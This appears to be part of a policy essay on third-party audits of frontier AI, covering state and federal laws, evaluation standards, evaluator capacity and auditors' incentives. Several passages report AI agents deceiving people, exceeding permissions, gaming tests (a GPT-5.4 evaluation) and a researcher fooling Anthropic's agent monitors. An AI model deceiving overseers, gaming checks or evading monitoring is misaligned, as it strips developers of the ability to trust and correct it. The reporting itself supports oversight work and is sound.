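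The penalties are small for companies of this size. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Anthropic earned that much about every 48 minutes in the first half of 2026. If a court treated a skipped audit as a single violation, the fine would cost far less than the illustrative $25 million audit described earlier. Most large companies would still comply, because openly breaking a safety law is embarrassing and gives lawyers and regulators a reason to look further.

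### The federal bill

The most demanding proposal in the United States is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill's compliance audit for "large" developers copies much of the Illinois audit, but explicitly gives auditors access to personnel and systems as well as records.

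Illinois law and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) define a large developer differently. Illinois counts only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The *FRONTIER Act* covers a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research has few customers and the least commercial reason to invite auditors. It could avoid the Illinois audit but not the federal one.

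A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use, and report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the company at the same time, whereas in the voluntary tests described earlier, the developer sees the results first.

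The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so its safeguards would count as adequate. Some people would reject that trade-off, particularly since the disaster may harm people who don't share in the benefits. A verifier would also have to estimate the probability of disaster, which nobody can do reliably.

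If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and defying either could cost $10 million a day. The ordinary penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so at the maximum rate, refusing an audit would cost more than the illustrative $25 million audit in under four weeks.

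The bill has made little progress. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their own successors. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless the current Congress passes it before its term ends in early January.

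### Attempts to override the states

Technology companies and the White House have tried since 2025 to replace state AI laws with lighter national rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Neither the order nor the proposed policy statement is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

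Pressure has worked better than law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told a Utah senator in February that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans, and that the bill died in the state Senate. The bill was milder than the law Illinois passed five months later.

Congress could decide how far states may regulate AI developers. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws on how companies build AI and required licensed auditors to check compliance every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November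 outline would let stricter state laws stand.

If Congress passed the July version of the bill in December 2027 and it displaced the Illinois law immediately, the Illinois audits would be dropped a few weeks before they were due to start, and federal audits wouldn't begin until December 2028. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage co-founded, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

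### Three ways a law can speed adoption

A law can impose the same cost on every competitor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers release their models nationwide. Developers seem to value this uniformity. Amodei asked for compulsory testing before he offered to embed evaluators voluntarily, and Representative Sam Liccardo of California said that large developers and safety advocates both support third-party auditing.

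An annual compliance audit doesn't delay releases, so it would put a developer at little disadvantage even if its rivals skipped it. Binding every developer to the same rule matters far more for pre-deployment testing, which can set a careful company back by weeks, but the American laws leave that testing voluntary. The laws also don't affect all developers quite equally. A state attorney general will find it hard to collect a fine from a developer in China, and a company can train a very capable open-weight model while staying under the laws' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

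Companies may also comply before they have to. Skadden advises developers to use the time before 2028 to build their compliance programmes. Several companies signed the EU's code in the summer of 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. But signing did not reliably predict how much outside testing a company disclosed. Meta refused to sign, yet its disclosed outside testing increased the most of any company in the *AI Safety Index*. xAI signed the safety chapter and then named no outside testers for Grok 4.1. Mistral signed the whole code, and the index found no public mention of outside tests there. Signatories report to the Commission in private, so xAI and Mistral may have done more than is public.

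There is no clear public case of a developer commissioning an audit early because of the Illinois law. Anthropic's promise of an annual procedural check looks similar, but it came five months before the governor signed the law. Some late amendments addressed Anthropic's concerns, so the company helped shape the law and may also have responded to it.

The third effect is that a legal duty makes auditors' work predictable. A non-profit that depends on pilots can't easily hire people for work that may never come. If eight developers each needed an annual audit the size of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI (six people for four months), the work would occupy 16 people full-time, a modest number but enough to matter in a field this small. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires.

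Governments can also create demand for audits through their purchasing, without requiring every developer to have one. The best American example is FedRAMP, a programme begun in 2011 for companies that sell cloud computing to federal agencies. Most have needed a security assessment by an accredited outside firm, and dozens of firms now do this work. Governments have shown little sign yet of requiring frontier AI audits in the same way. The Pentagon did use its buying power against Anthropic this year, but because the company had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. States may have more room to set purchasing conditions than they have used. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave their purchasing rules alone, so a state that lost its audit law under the Act could still refuse to buy from unaudited developers.

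### Are mandatory audits premature?

Critics of mandates can cite evaluators' own doubts about the tests. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being watched. If a law required a test that doesn't work, developers would pay for it and the public might trust the result.

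Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made the legal version of this objection at a debate on 1 December, arguing that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures and against which standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Illinois's law is open to this objection because it requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which barely exist for frontier AI.

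The objection is much stronger against some audits than others. An Illinois auditor will mostly check facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the right person approved the release, and this doesn't require a mature science of evaluation. The objection would apply fully to the federal bill's licensed verifiers, because they would need that science to judge whether safeguards are adequate.

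Weak methods can also be a reason for a mandate. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power and called for laws that set how extensive the tests must be. Evaluators are unlikely to improve their methods much in that time. A minimum testing period would help, but neither the Illinois law nor the federal bill sets one.

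Schruers also warned that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use, and the estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it shows little about the cost of auditing a few very large companies. The revenue thresholds already exempt small companies, and a stronger criticism is that they do so even when those companies have dangerous models.

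The worry about fixing rules too early is stronger. Illinois and the federal bill both use the number of training operations to determine which developers are covered. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and would no longer be covered. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

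Lawmakers have mostly answered such concerns by phasing in duties. Illinois moved its audit date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified what auditors should examine. The federal bill would require officials to review the minimum content of safety frameworks every year and to withdraw a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. The drawback of waiting is that, at the recent pace of about one new leading model every seven weeks, roughly 11 leading models will have been superseded between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of its audit duty.

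Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker whose bill the White House opposed, supports oversight. But he said at the same debate that Utah was still considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### Aeroplanes and medicines

American aviation companies asked for regulation. In the early 1920s anyone could fly passengers without a licence in an uninspected aircraft. Travelling stunt pilots crashed often, which frightened off the customers, investors and insurers that serious operators needed. Industry leaders concluded that commercial flying wouldn't grow without federal safety rules, and they supported the Air Commerce Act, which President Coolidge signed in May 1926. The Commerce Department began to license pilots and certify aircraft within a year.

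AI developers share some of those motives, since an accident at one company hurts the others' reputation. But the airlines of 1926 had few customers to lose by waiting, and they needed public confidence before they could have much of a market. Anthropic and OpenAI have sold billions of dollars' worth of AI without compulsory audits. The government was also the airlines' most important customer, through contracts to carry mail, so it had a direct interest in their safety.

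The United States began requiring safety tests for new drugs only after a disaster. Under a 1906 law, companies could sell new medicines without testing their safety, and a bill to strengthen that law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the drug's taste, smell and appearance but not its toxicity. The drug killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

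In June 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug. If the agency didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could go ahead. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress began requiring the agency's approval and proof that a drug worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 rules had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. Economists have disputed the size of that effect ever since.

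A bill was already pending when the elixir killed people in 1937, which is one reason Congress could act within months. The FRONTIER Act is also pending, but the attack on Hugging Face was a much smaller shock than those deaths. At the December debate, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group and wants strong federal rules, didn't expect one either.

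## Can standards and shared testing capacity speed adoption?

Developers and evaluators can reduce the burden of audits without Congress. When a developer and an evaluator first work together, they usually have to negotiate a contract, complete a security review and argue over what the evaluator may publish. If they settled more of this in advance, a developer that already wants outside scrutiny could get more of it sooner. In the audit game, reducing the payoff a developer loses by accepting an audit from 6 to anything below 3 made accepting the better choice whatever the rival did. Standards alone are unlikely to reduce the real burden that far, because they don't shorten the test or make a published fault less embarrassing.

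### Costs that developers could pay once

| Cost | What the industry could do once | What each audit would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Agree on confidentiality, redaction and publication | Dates, scope and the models to test |
| Secure access | Agree on safeguards for each level of access | Accounts, devices and supervision |
| Test sets | Build the tasks and check that they work | Some new private tasks, since old ones leak |
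| Reporting format | List what every report must disclose | The analysis |
| Trained people | Train and accredit evaluators | Their time |

Contracts are the simplest case. If six developers each negotiate separately with ten evaluators, they need 6 × 10 = 60 agreements. If they all use the same terms, each organization accepts them once, for a total of 16 acceptances. An eleventh evaluator would then accept the common terms once instead of negotiating six more agreements.

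The immediate saving would be much smaller, because most of the possible pairs of developers and testers don't work together. The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 names 14 outside testers in 19 pairings for the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Common terms would have taken 18 acceptances, one from each developer and tester, instead of 19 agreements. But those 18 acceptances would have covered all 56 possible pairings, so the main benefit of common terms is that they make it easier to try a new tester. Anthropic, which had one listed tester, could have added a second without starting a new negotiation.

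In finance, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, publishes protocols that amend derivatives contracts. A firm that signs a protocol once changes its contracts with every other firm that has signed. More than 10,000 firms joined the protocol that dealt with the end of Libor, an interest-rate benchmark. AI developers have nothing similar. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce had different rules on publication, even though they were announced on the same day.

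### The standards that exist

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, and SecureBio helped develop it and applies it to every model assessment. SecureBio disclosed how little time it had with GPT-6 Astra under this standard.

SecureBio's published practices show what AEF-1 means for an evaluator. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. It chooses its own methods, never accepts payment that depends on the results, and tells readers if it had too little access to reach a sound judgement.

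The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments describes what member companies do or have considered doing, and the Forum states that it isn't setting standards. The report is most useful as a guide to matching the assessment to the risk. If a model is far from a dangerous threshold, the Forum thinks it may be enough for an outsider to confirm selected results. It suggests adding independent tests when a model is close to a threshold.

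OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is about making results interpretable. OpenAI wants each report to make clear whether a test measures the most a model can do, compares models under equal conditions, or checks how well safeguards resist attack. It also wants evaluators to describe the harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps.

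These details can change a result greatly. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting flaws in them, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest setting. Without a common reporting format, readers could easily mistake differences like these for differences between models.

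The UK institute's Inspect software is a more practical approach to the same problem. The institute released it in 2024 for anyone to use and modify. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the test and records what happened. To repeat the test on another company's model, the evaluator may have to change little more than the model's name.

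Evaluators seem to adopt shared software more readily than developers adopt shared contract terms, probably because software saves work without requiring anyone to give up control. METR moved its time-horizon tests, which estimate how long a task a model can complete, from an older system, Vivaria, to Inspect. It announced the change and retested models so that readers could still compare them. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of evaluations, which at least one government unit uses. Transluce reported on a fundraising page that more than 25 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo, had used Docent, its tool for analysing what AI agents did during a test.

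Reporting standards have multiplied. Besides AEF-1 and OpenAI's list, evaluators can use STREAM, which currently focuses on chemical and biological tests, or the template in *Audit Cards* (2025), which includes auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and resources. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, added its own guide for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Most of these formats cover similar information, so a thorough report could satisfy several of them. But if each developer and government prefers a different one, evaluators will spend time reformatting the same findings.

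### What developers offer and what evaluators ask for

| Document or exercise | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's report | Only the minimum information necessary; a version with limited safety training may help | Calls for rules on sharing findings that protect commercial secrets; gives evaluators no right to publish |
| OpenAI's playbook | Advice on getting a model's best performance; reasoning traces where evaluators need them; no minimum time | Lists what reports should contain, subject to confidentiality; doesn't settle who approves them |
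| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | A near-final version and one without safeguards; the evaluator discloses any shortfall | The evaluator controls its own report; the developer can't remove unfavourable findings |
| METR's pilot of early 2026 | The most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, information about internal use | Developers approve the release of non-public evidence but have no editorial control |

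The two sides largely agree on what makes a good evaluation. Both want evaluators to test something close to the released model, explain their methods and admit their limits. They disagree about who decides when access is sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the timing and depth of an assessment to the developer, and expects assessors to show that they can protect secrets before they receive any. Under AEF-1, the developer can refuse access, but the evaluator tells the public if the refusal weakened its conclusions.

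Government institutes lean towards the evaluators' position on openness. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency, except for details that could help someone cause harm or spoil future tests. But UK AISI reported that participants in a discussion of evaluation practice still saw two open questions: what to share and how flexible report templates should be. A standard won't save much negotiation if it leaves open the hardest terms, which take the longest to negotiate.

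Security may be easier to standardise. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts from developers, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. It identifies seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. It rates each risk for six kinds of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals, training data or computing systems, and assigns protective measures to the developer, the evaluator or both.

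A developer could use a matrix like this to decide in advance what to require of evaluators at each level. Someone who only sends questions might need well-protected login details and an expiry date, while someone who handles the weights might have to work on site. The ratings are provisional. Google supported the project, though developers' involvement may also make them more willing to use the result.

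### One assessment for four developers

METR's pilot of early 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, tested a different way to share costs. It asked whether AI agents inside the companies might cause harm deliberately. (METR also lists Amazon among its partners for pilot risk assessments, but the published report covers only the other four.)

The companies told METR how they monitored their agents and gave it some details of how their models worked. METR combined this with evidence from six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

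METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

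METR has not published the cost of the pilot, so the saving is hard to measure. The largest saving was probably in design, since METR could use one set of questions and tasks for all four companies. If designing an assessment cost $4 million and carrying it out cost $1 million per company, four separate assessments would cost $20 million, and a shared one would cost $8 million.

METR's main findings describe the four companies as a group, so no company had to go first. For the same reason, customers can't use those findings to choose the company with the best safeguards.

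Some testing work can't be shared between companies. For the pilot, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR thought Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. METR found that the quality of monitoring varied between companies, so it could infer little from this test about monitoring elsewhere. METR's later test of OpenAI's monitors also took three weeks.

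METR set out how it would like to continue in October. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to proposals on three subjects:

- *Alignment:* how to analyse a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing the evidence of worse misbehaviour.
- *Control:* whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- *Research acceleration:* how much AI automation is speeding up the developer's progress.

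The proposals cover how developers could work with METR, so they aren't yet an industry standard. They could become one if other evaluators adopted the same questions. A developer could then prepare its evidence once and show it to whichever evaluator was available.

### Testing a model without sharing secrets

In an ordinary outside test, the developer runs the model on its own servers and can record the evaluator's questions. To run the model itself, the evaluator would need a copy of the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need privacy, and that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly.

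Evaluators want to keep their questions private because a developer that trained a model on them would make the test worthless. SecureBio's contracts forbid this, but it also keeps some tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the other tasks than on these, the other tasks may have leaked. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train models to pass particular tasks.

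A secure enclave could protect both sides' secrets with hardware. It is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read. A test would work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program to run the test, and both inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed digital fingerprint of it. Both sides check that it matches the code they inspected.
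3. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. Each side releases its decryption key only to the enclave with the right fingerprint.
4. The program tests the model and releases only what both sides agreed to in advance, such as an overall score.
5. The enclave erases the model and the questions.

The evaluator tests the model without holding its weights or revealing the questions to the developer. The program could also record a fingerprint of the model to help the evaluator check later whether the developer released the same version that was tested.

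The detailed public demonstrations have used small models. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, used GPT-2 in one early trial with Anthropic and the UK institute. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and fits easily on one chip. A frontier model runs across many chips, so the enclave has to protect all of them and the connections between them. Testing an AI agent is harder still, because it may work for hours and use tools or websites outside the enclave, and each exchange could reveal something. Developers would also have to adapt closely guarded software to run inside the enclave. Google is trying to apply such methods to proprietary models in its double-blind pilot.

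Even with better hardware, enclaves are best suited to well-understood tests that evaluators run repeatedly. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from 13 hours to 6 because people reviewed what the model had done and found cheating, which an enclave that released only the score would have hidden. Releasing the full record might show the evaluator how the model reasons, which is one of the secrets that developers most want to keep.

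### Waiting for an evaluator

Even with perfect contracts and secure hardware, a developer may have to wait for somebody to do the work. Suppose that three developers finish models in the same week, each needs a four-week test, and only one team is qualified. The third developer waits eight weeks before its test even begins, which is longer than the seven weeks that the median leading model stays on top. With two teams it would wait four weeks, and with three it wouldn't wait at all. Evaluators therefore need more staff than their average workload suggests, and somebody has to pay for the quiet weeks. (One proposal, in Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, is a common fund paid for by developers.)

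Many of the testing organisations are tiny. In *Third-Party Evals* (Pour, 2024), the head of Harmony Intelligence said his company had four research engineers after its first year. Governments have more people, but not enough to test everything. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, or about 15 a year.

METR has plenty of money by the standards of the field. In November 2025 it said that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million well in 2026, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Yet it lists nine model evaluation reports for 2025 and only two for 2026, from June and September. This is partly a choice, because METR now thinks that assessing whole companies periodically is much more promising for misalignment than testing one model at release. But a shortage of staff time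 was also a factor with GPT-5.5, so money hasn't removed the limit on METR's testing capacity.

The Frontier Model Forum says that few people can yet both draw out a model's full abilities and judge a specialised danger. A biologist may know which laboratory step is hardest but not how to get the best answer from a model, and an engineer may have the opposite problem. Developers also want to hire people with both skills, and they usually pay more than outside testers do.

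Training new evaluators slows the work at first. If an organisation with ten experienced evaluators hires five newcomers, and each takes up 30% of an experienced colleague's time for a year, the organisation loses the equivalent of 1.5 evaluators that year. It has 15 trained evaluators afterwards if everyone stays. An organisation that waits for a legal deadline before hiring would therefore have the least capacity just as demand rose.

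Accreditation could reduce the time developers spend checking evaluators. An accrediting body would examine each evaluator's competence, independence and security, and all developers could rely on the result. With six developers and ten evaluators, ten examinations could replace as many as 60. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described accreditation standards as at an early stage, though California's new law and the federal bill would create official approval for some evaluators.

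Accreditation doesn't train evaluators, and strict requirements could reduce their number at first. METR is among the most experienced, but attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026. If an accreditor had suspended METR during an investigation, several developers might have lost their main outside evaluator. Matching requirements to the level of access would reduce this problem, because a small group that tests models through an ordinary interface wouldn't need the security of one that handles model weights.

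Governments can also approve private testers directly. Scale AI says that the American government's testing office authorised it as an independent evaluator, and that developers of any size can have their models tested and decide whether to share the results with the government. This adds testing capacity that the government doesn't have to build. But if developers can decide after seeing the results, they can withhold bad ones.

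### Would early standards lock in bad methods?

Critics of early standards worry that everyone will keep using a poor test because it has become official. The field has changed quickly enough to make this a serious concern. OpenAI notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking a question and grading the answer. Evaluators who still used those methods would miss most of what an AI agent can do with tools and several hours. METR's original time-horizon tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and by late 2025 frontier models could complete many of them.

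Standards can also favour the organisations that help write them. A large developer can afford a compliance team, and a well-known evaluator can shape the rules around what it already does. OpenAI asks evaluators to include its Codex software when they test its models' capabilities. This is reasonable because customers are likely to use the models with Codex, and evaluators could miss a dangerous ability with a weaker setup. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible common harness for comparing different companies' coding agents, where it might favour models that OpenAI trained to work with it.

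One answer is to keep a standard's goals fixed and let the methods change. The standard could require evaluators to check whether a model cheated on a test and report what they found, but let them use whichever technique works best that year. Car safety testing works similarly. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe, has made its tests harder several times since 1997. A five-star rating doesn't mean the same thing from year to year, but buyers can still compare cars tested under the same rules.

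However, broad goals leave room for evasion. Europe's code, for example, calls for "appropriate" access without clearly defining it, and a developer could decide that very little is appropriate. Some requirements, such as a minimum number of working days, disclosure of who paid, and the evaluator's right to say that its access was inadequate, can be specific without depending on the current state of the science. A rule giving evaluators at least 20 business days, which AEF-1 treats as often necessary, would still be useful after they had replaced every test they use today. Developers would also find it harder to accept than another reporting template, because it could delay a release.

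## Do developers' incentives favour weak audits?

A developer that welcomes a new reporting template but resists a 20-day minimum for testing may be following its incentives. Outsiders can easily see that an audit took place but not how good it was, so a developer gets much of the credit even for a shallow one. The developer also decides which auditors to admit, and often pays them, so auditors have reason to compete for its approval. If this is true, audits could become common but remain weak.

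### How much credit a shallow audit earns

Outsiders see very little of how evaluations are done. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that transparency about evaluations is "quite poor overall right now", and system cards often give results with few details of how testers reached them. Specialists notice more, and when OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in November, journalists and researchers were criticising the terms within two days. How much such criticism matters to the developer depends on how many of its customers, investors and regulators take notice of it.

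Take the illustrative $25 million audit from earlier, which prevents expected losses of $10 million and brings in $20 million from customers. Suppose a shallow audit costs $5 million and finds nothing. If *q* is the share of customers who can tell the two apart, the developer's gains in millions are:

- thorough audit: 10 + 20 − 25 = 5
- shallow audit: 20 × (1 − *q*) − 5

If no customers can tell a thorough audit from a shallow one, the shallow audit brings in 15 and is clearly the better choice for the developer. The thorough audit is the better choice only if more than half of customers can tell the two apart.

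The result changes if a missed fault would cost four times as much. The thorough audit is then worth 35, and the developer should choose it even if no customer learns how good it was. So a developer that fears an expensive accident has its own reason to want a thorough audit, but it can get most of that benefit without letting the auditor publish anything. Its incentives then favour a private audit more than a weak one. This fits the record, since developers have expanded evaluators' access more than their freedom to publish.

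### Auditors who want to be invited back

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say that their payments to testers don't depend on the findings, but future contracts still might. An evaluator that earns $1 million from a developer and hopes for four more contracts of the same size could lose $4 million by offending it.

Evaluators that refuse developers' money can still have reasons to stay on good terms with them. NPR reports METR's disclosure that its work with non-public models and its free use of developers' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also works out of a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some of the people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Few evaluators have disclosed this much. METR and Redwood also admitted that fear of deterring developers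 influenced how they wrote up the Hugging Face attack.

Some evidence suggests that developers' incentives do not favour weak audits. METR told Anthropic three times that parts of its reasoning were weak, and Anthropic later gave METR the deepest access on record. SecureBio published how few days OpenAI had given it for its evaluation. Evaluators get work mainly because of their reputation, which they would lose if they approved everything.

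But Arthur Andersen had a reputation to protect too. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. Tech Policy Press uses the case to argue that financial dependence undermines oversight, since Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen's auditing business collapsed in 2002.

Nobody has measured whether AI evaluators soften their findings to please developers. Economists have measured it for pollution auditors in India.

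### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat set up a scheme that required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The auditor visited several times a year, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator, which could shut down a factory that broke the limits.

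Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
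- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The researchers also had pollution re-measured at factories under the old rules. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), while the true figure was 59%. An implausible number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors made them up.

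Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory complied when it didn't. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

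The experiment changed all the rules at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The higher fee may have mattered a lot, because factories had often paid auditors less than honest measurement would cost. Gujarat's regulator nonetheless found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### What carries over to AI

The study is the best evidence that auditors who depend on the companies they examine will report what those companies want to hear, and that changing who picks and pays the auditors can fix this quickly. Its findings are harder to apply to AI.

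Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions twice and compare both readings with the same legal limit, but two honest evaluators can get very different results from the same AI model, as METR's corrected estimate for GPT-5.4 showed. A different result on a second test therefore doesn't prove that anyone lied. Re-checks would work better on plain facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran.

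Random assignment requires many qualified auditors, and AI has few. If three teams can assess whether a model schemes against its developer, and one of them has a conflict of interest, only two are left to choose from.

AI evaluators seem more likely to accept a narrow task, report on it accurately and leave the worst risk unexamined than to invent results. There is no public evidence of them inventing any. Paying OpenAI's embedded assessors from a central pool, for example, wouldn't widen the access OpenAI has agreed to give them. Whoever assigned the assessors would also need the power to set their scope.

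Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because a regulator read the audit reports and could punish polluters. Most AI evaluations go to the developer first, and no authority has to act on them.

### Why bounties for auditors can backfire

If auditors are too lenient, a government might consider paying them for each offender they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this can go wrong.

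In the model, 50 auditors each decide whether to invest in good methods, which costs 1 unit. In the main example, a good auditor catches an unsafe AI company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. The 50 companies must accept an audit. They can see how good their auditor is and choose to be safe always, never, or only when the auditor is good. The government can't tell good auditors from poor ones. Over time, auditors and companies copy their most successful peers.

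Bova and his co-authors compare two ways to pay auditors. Under "Adversarial Incentives", the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Under "Vigilant Incentives", it pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table uses their formulas with a payment of 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Refundable payment, good auditor | Refundable payment, poor auditor |
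|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

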